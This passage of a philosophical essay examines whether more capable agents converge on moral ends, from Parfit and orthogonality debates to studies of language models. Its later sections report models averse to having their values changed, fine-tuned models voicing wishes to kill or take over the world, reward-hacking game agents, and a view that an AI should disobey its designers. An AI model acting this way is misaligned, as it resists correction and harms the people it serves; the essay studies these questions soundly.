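Parfit's example has to involve future agony because a person already in agony has an attitude that a Humean can cite as the source of a reason to end it. On Parfit's account, no sensation is bad in itself. It is bad to have a sensation that one intensely dislikes, and people like or dislike sensations without having any reason to. They can dislike only sensations they are feeling now, so a person can face next week's agony without yet having the dislike that a Humean could cite.

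David Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, but denies that this is a problem for Humeans. He proposes a Reasons Transfer Principle: if someone will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help bring it about. When the agony comes, the sufferer will want it to stop, so he has a reason now to prevent it. Sobel thinks Humeans can adopt this principle because it serves whatever concerns a person turns out to have, without requiring her to care about anything in particular. A principle that everyone must help people in distress differs because it might serve none of her concerns. If Parfit insists that the resulting view is not subjectivism, Sobel advises Humeans to keep the view and give up the label.

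Chappell replies that Sobel's principle still gives future desires authority whatever they are for. If someone were going to want agony, without enjoying it in any way, or to want to count blades of grass, those desires would create reasons just as good as the desire for agony to end. He finds this hard to accept, as many people will. But this is a new objection, and Sobel's principle seems to answer the original argument, because it gives the indifferent man a reason to avoid his agony. Parfit's own view helps Sobel here, since it also traces the badness of agony to a dislike that nobody has any reason to have.

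Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, he has shown only that people have a reason to avoid their own agony. To reach morality, he must also show that they have a reason to prevent other people's agony.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. This man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He makes no mistake about how the operation will feel, and he knows that when Tuesday arrives he will mind as much as anyone would. (Bostrom borrows the character in defending his orthogonality thesis.)

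Michael Smith suggested that Humeans can criticise this man too, because his concerns draw an arbitrary line that makes his desires less coherent. Parfit replied, in a passage that Sobel quotes, that the line is arbitrary only because we have no reason to mind an ordeal less if it falls on a Tuesday, though we do have reason to mind it less if it is less painful. Those are claims about object-given reasons, which Humeans reject. Chappell adds that the man could become consistent by being indifferent to agony on every day of the week, but he would then be worse off. So a lack of coherence does not seem to explain what is wrong with him.

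Sharon Street defends him in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She accepts that if his values are coherent, he has no reason now to avoid the agony on Tuesday. She thinks the case seems absurd because people do not imagine it fully. Anyone who met a man talking like this would suspect that he was confused, or that he would change his mind once he pictured the operation vividly. The example rules out both possibilities, which leaves a creature with a very strange psychology. Street thinks that once people have this creature clearly in view, they will be less sure that it is making a mistake.

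Street plausibly explains why the man seems confused. Her explanation may not remove the thought that he has a reason to avoid the operation, because that thought rests on how much he will suffer on Tuesday, not on whether he seems confused. But Parfit has no further argument that would persuade someone who does not share this thought. He believes that people can simply recognise such truths, much as they recognise that an argument is valid.

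### The Convergence Claim

That makes disagreement a serious problem for Parfit. Two people who disagree about the height of a tree can measure it, but if they disagree about whether Tuesday's agony matters, and neither has overlooked anything, each can appeal only to what seems evident to her. Parfit thinks that when others disagree with us and we have no reason to think we are more likely to be right, we should at least doubt our own view, and may doubt that anyone is right. He could not easily dismiss that last possibility, because he had written that "it would be a tragedy if there was no single true morality".

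He answers with what he calls the Convergence Claim. It says that people would have similar normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about reasons and about what they ought to do, if everyone

- knew all of the relevant non-normative facts,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
- was not subject to any distorting influence.

If this is true, actual disagreements do little to undermine Parfit's view, because they come from ignorance, confusion, haste or bias. Otherwise, some people would go on disagreeing without any of these faults, and Parfit would have no good reason to trust his own side's intuitions.

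Nobody has ever met all four conditions, so the claim is hard to test. Self-interest is a fair example for the condition about distorting influences, since people can often detect it without first deciding who is right. But if Parfit counted Street's creature as distorted merely because it did not mind pain on Tuesdays, the claim would be true by definition and would no longer answer the argument from disagreement.

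Parfit does not need agreement about everything. In his *Responses* to critics, he says that some normative questions have no answer, and that truths about the relative value of very different things are often imprecise. He also tries to show that the great moral theories are closer than they look. He argues that Kant's formula should ask what everyone could rationally will, not what each person could, and that it should ignore the general policy behind an act, since an egoist who rescues a drowning child in the hope of a reward has a bad policy but does nothing wrong. Parfit says that Kant's formula, with these changes, supports the rules whose general acceptance would make things go best. He says the same of a revised version of T. M. Scanlon's theory that right acts follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Simon Kirchin objected that this agreement comes from throwing away much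 of what made the theories distinctive. Parfit replied that, just as a crew may have to jettison cargo to save the passengers, a theory may have to give up some of its claims to save the more important ones.

This is some evidence that thoughtful people can move closer to agreement. But Kantians and consequentialists (who judge acts by their results) already agree that other people's suffering matters, so agreement between them is weak evidence of what a mind that began with no such concern would believe.

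### Knowing a reason and being unmoved

Even if Parfit is right and every careful thinker would come to believe that agony matters, they might not all do anything about it. In *Normativity*, Parfit discusses Richard Hare's story about a young Swiss guest who read a book by Camus and despaired, believing that nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that to say something matters is only to express concern about it. The young man was concerned about several things, so he cheered up. Parfit thinks Hare missed the point, because the guest was asking whether anything really matters, and finding out what he cares about can't answer that.

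Parfit therefore separates normative force from motivating force. A fact has normative force if it counts in favour of doing something, and motivating force if it moves someone to do it. Parfit holds that neither implies the other. Unlike Williams, he thinks the indifferent man has a strong reason to avoid Tuesday's agony whether or not any deliberation would move him. The man could come to believe that he has this reason and still not be moved by it. Parfit would say that the man was not fully rational, since he thinks full rationality includes responding to the reasons one is aware of, but that criticism does not imply that the man will change.

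Nagel keeps the authority claim and the motivation claim closer together. In 1970 he makes both. On his view, a person who judges that there is a reason to help already accepts a justification that can move her, unless something interferes. His later work keeps the authority claim in a weaker form, in which agent-neutral reasons to relieve suffering compete with reasons of other kinds. He also limits the claim to beings with a general capacity to form an objective view of what they should do. If cockroaches cannot think about what they should do, he writes, there is nothing they should do. He comes close to the belief claim when he expects that people who think objectively will find some values impossible to deny, but he does not say that they would agree about morality as a whole, and he makes no capability prediction.

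Parfit also makes the authority claim, since he thinks everyone has reason to care about other people's suffering as well as their own, though he adds that people often have sufficient reason to favour themselves or those close to them. He accepts the motivation claim only because of how he defines full rationality. His Convergence Claim is the most explicit version of the belief claim that any of these philosophers offers. It concerns what people would believe under its four conditions. Parfit does not predict that agents will come closer to meeting those conditions as they become more capable, or that those who do will act on their new beliefs.

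## Whether greater capability would bring moral ends

None of these philosophers predicts that more capable agents would become moral, but Kant's view can supply a premise for that prediction. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considers what would happen if machines designed machines more intelligent than themselves, which then did the same. He suggests that if Kant is right, this "intelligence explosion" might bring a "morality explosion" with it.

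1. More intelligent systems tend to be more rational.
2. Rationality constrains values, because some values are more rational than others.
3. A fully rational system would be fully moral.
4. An intelligence explosion would therefore produce machines that are far more moral than people, and presumably benign.

Chalmers does not endorse the argument. He says that intelligence and rationality may not go together, and that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not increase with intelligence. Even if intelligence constrains values, more intelligent systems might not have more moral ones. One can also reject Kant's view, and Chalmers himself leans towards Hume's, though he is not certain.

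The special kind of rationality is the argument's biggest problem. The first premise is plausible if "rational" means good at planning, and the third is plausible if it means responsive to the moral law, but the argument works only if the word has the same meaning in both.

Even if "rationality" has a single meaning throughout the argument, a positive correlation between intelligence and rationality and another between rationality and morality do not guarantee one between intelligence and morality. The first two could both be 0.6 while the third was −0.28. A claim about fully rational systems also may not hold for partly rational ones. Self-control, for example, is presumably part of rationality, but it makes Kant's scoundrel more dangerous.

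### Orthogonality without Hume

Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis would hold even if Hume was wrong and beliefs alone could motivate. Suppose that believing that killing is wrong would by itself give a paperclip maximiser some motive not to kill. Its desire for paperclips might still always outweigh that motive. It might also never form the belief, because high intelligence may not require it. Or its mind might be so alien that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire.

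A superintelligence would need to know a great deal about human morality to predict what people do, but it could have that knowledge without forming the corresponding moral beliefs. Similarly, an atheist historian can explain a medieval heresy trial without accepting the theology.

Bostrom also allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Full understanding might require a faculty that planning and prediction do not, in which case a machine could excel at both without having that faculty.

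We can't infer from any of this how likely an intelligent machine is to have bad ends. Bostrom says an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values, but that is a guess about engineering.

### Could a superintelligence question its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticize the argument that AI threatens human survival because a superintelligence would escape human control and could have any goal. They think the word "intelligence" changes its meaning partway through this argument. People expect a superintelligence to escape control because they imagine human-like general intelligence, only much more of it, but they think it could have any goal because they are then imagining only instrumental rationality.

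Programs already play Go better than any human, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go program would have to think about its power supply and whether to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that such a program is supposed to be capable of, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts supposedly beyond it, such as "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They find this division arbitrary. Human beings sometimes decide on reflection that a goal is bad and give it up, and it is unclear why something that exceeds them in nearly every kind of thinking could not do the same.

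In his reply to Müller and Cannon, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Olle Häggström (2021) agrees that a superintelligence could question its goals, but argues that it would judge any new goal by the ones it already has. For example, a paperclip maximiser might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it still wants only paperclips, it would ask which goal would lead to more of them, and the answer would nearly always be its current one. Dung makes the same point by separating abilities from motives. He argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world without being motivated to act on their conclusions.

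The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary then looks less arbitrary. A tax lawyer may study accounting, politics and the psychology of inspectors to lower a client's tax bill. However widely she studies, asking what would lower the bill never turns into asking whether she should lower it.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises a mountain-sized heap of them if it does. The maximiser agrees because this will lead to more paperclips. In an example from Bostrom, an agent makes keeping its commitments a final end, and lets others verify this, because otherwise nobody would trust it enough to make a deal. A capable agent could acquire something like a moral end this way without any moral insight. But it would have this reason only while it needed the cooperation of others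 who could check its ends.

### Whether the replies assume Hume's picture

Dung states the principle behind this defence, which is that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to goals the system already has. Williams said something similar about human beings, but Nagel's account of motivated desires contradicts it. Anyone who claims the principle is true of all possible agents is therefore assuming the point in dispute.

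The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had never really been to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until something worthier came along. No change of goals could count against this answer, and Häggström concedes that it has "a bit of circularity to it".

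But to show that a superintelligence could keep a bad goal, he and Dung need only one possible design, in which a system judges everything, including changes to its goal, by its current goal. Chalmers accepts that such designs are possible, at least for limited systems, but he doubts that every AI will have one and is not convinced that they are an effective route to AI. The remaining disagreement is largely about engineering, and here Müller and Cannon have a fair point, because humans are generally intelligent and do revise their goals.

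Dung offers two explanations of why machines might differ. The first is that final human goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. People who have starved themselves to death for a political cause seem to be counterexamples. The second, better explanation is that in reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to collect as much of it as it can, so its goal comes from outside its reasoning. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles for points instead of playing the game as intended, and becoming very good at this did not lead them to reassess the goal of collecting points. Dung leaves open whether every kind of reward could produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence.

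The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested, partly on the basis of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, highly capable systems would tend to be morally responsive too. Dung replies that this concerns moral abilities, not goals. That reply is right if being "responsive" just means being good at noticing moral considerations. But if a system could learn to understand people well only by coming to care about them a little, greater capability would tend to bring better ends, and a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be little more than a theoretical possibility. Nobody has shown that learning works this way, and some psychopaths seem to understand their victims fairly well without caring about them.

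### Moral truth, moral knowledge and motivation

Häggström also says that most of his reply would fail only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and knowing it would compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it but does not rule it out.

Each part has respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be required is moved to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

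Internalists usually claim less than Häggström's condition demands. Many say only that a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Many also say that other motives can outweigh this moral motivation, so an overwhelming desire for paperclips could still prevail.

Dung rejects the argument even if the strongest version of internalism is true. Strong internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that she is not really judging that she ought to do what she advises, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory. They would say the same of a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Their theory only tells us how to describe such a machine, which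 Dung remarks "is not comforting".

His reply also casts doubt on the claim that a superintelligence would know the moral truth. If only someone who is motivated not to kill can sincerely judge that killing is wrong, we can't assume that intelligence alone would lead a machine to that judgement. But the reply works only against internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Someone might instead hold that seeing a moral truth clearly produces a new motive, as Nagel did about reasons in 1970. That would be a prediction about how minds work, and the best answer to it is Bostrom's suggestion that seeing such truths may take more than intelligence.

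Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives a recent version of the hopeful view. She argues that if moral truths are like mathematical ones, humans and machines have a decent chance of agreeing about them. She also insists that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, since a free agent can choose to do wrong. Yet she predicts that an AI that is a genuine moral agent will follow the objective values it discovers. This prediction seems unsupported unless a genuine moral agent is by definition one that wants to do right.

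### Whose interests would convergent values serve?

Sekatskaya thinks such an AI would have a duty to disobey if its designers' values conflicted with the true ones. She also expects it to reject any values under which it would be a mere tool.

*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) argues that even if Kant was right and the values of rational beings converge, it is "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume, as people tend to, that they would converge on something friendly to humans. Superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose, or even a God, to which human beings are irrelevant.

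How people would fare if machines became moral depends on which morality is true. Kant's forbids treating any rational being merely as a means, so machines that converged on it would have to respect people. Hedonistic utilitarianism, which says that only pleasure and suffering matter, is less reassuring. Häggström cites Bostrom's example of a superintelligence that accepts this theory and turns all the matter it can reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement for that, so it would not preserve them. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which almost all of the accessible universe is devoted to pleasure and humans keep the Milky Way.

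The essay adds that trying to build friendly machines might backfire. It argues that to benefit people reliably, a machine must understand what it is like to have goals that can fail and relationships that can go badly. It holds that only a rational agent could understand this, and that rational agents' values would converge, possibly on something that leaves humans out. But it is doubtful that a machine would need this understanding, since a vet can reliably help a snake with very little idea of what it is like to be one.

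Convergence could also be partial. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, the AI could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order holds, it can settle on only one. There might instead be several goals it could settle on, some much better for people than others. Designers would then need to give the AI a starting goal that would lead to a good one.

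### What trained models show

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose between pairs of them. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), fitted so that the probability of choosing x over y came as close as possible to

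Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest had cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Different models' preferences also grew more alike, as one might hope from the belief claim, but they were not especially moral. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is reassuring, but also more averse to having their values changed.

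These stated preferences may not guide the models' behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. But it found no reliable effect when it used these preferences to encourage the models to work harder.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models begin the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences. When models chose which questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the frequency of preference cycles was −0.67. The models' shared preferences were mostly a liking for abstract musing and a dislike of questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. They avoided such questions about 86% of the time when the alternative was otherwise similar. More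 capable models had a stronger aversion to tedious work. All 20 models also disliked questions that asked for an ethical judgement.

Other experiments show how easily training can make a capable model worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on flawed code presented as teaching material. Some of the bad answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world. Bad answers made up about 20% of responses to eight questions that the researchers had picked out as interesting, but only 6% of responses to the 48 questions chosen in advance.

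Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested for it in 12 open models. They trained one copy of each model on secure code and another on flawed code, then had both complete 240 sentences. Only two models became consistently worse from the flawed code, both of them very large (235 billion and 671 billion parameters). Across all the models, the effect tended to grow with size (correlation 0.67). Training usually damaged a model only after it had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the damage while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

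The bad character may come from what the model learned before the extra training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to an existing pattern of internal activity associated with a persona. Suppressing the pattern during the extra training reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model without that training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

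These results count against any simple version of the capability prediction, because larger models were easier to corrupt in this way. They are much weaker evidence about where ideal reflection would lead, because nobody gave the models a chance to examine their values at length and reject them. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models agree because they learned from much the same text, which would produce agreement whether or not the shared values were right. Developers then train the models towards values they have chosen, and in the code experiments researchers pushed the models towards worse ones.

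A better test would start several systems with different data and different goals, let them revise those goals, and see whether they adopted the same ones. The researchers would have to keep human moral writing out of the data, or agreement might only reflect what the systems had read. But Parfit's Convergence Claim is about thinkers who share the same normative concepts, and AI systems now get theirs from human writing, so excluding moral writing might leave them without the concepts the claim requires.
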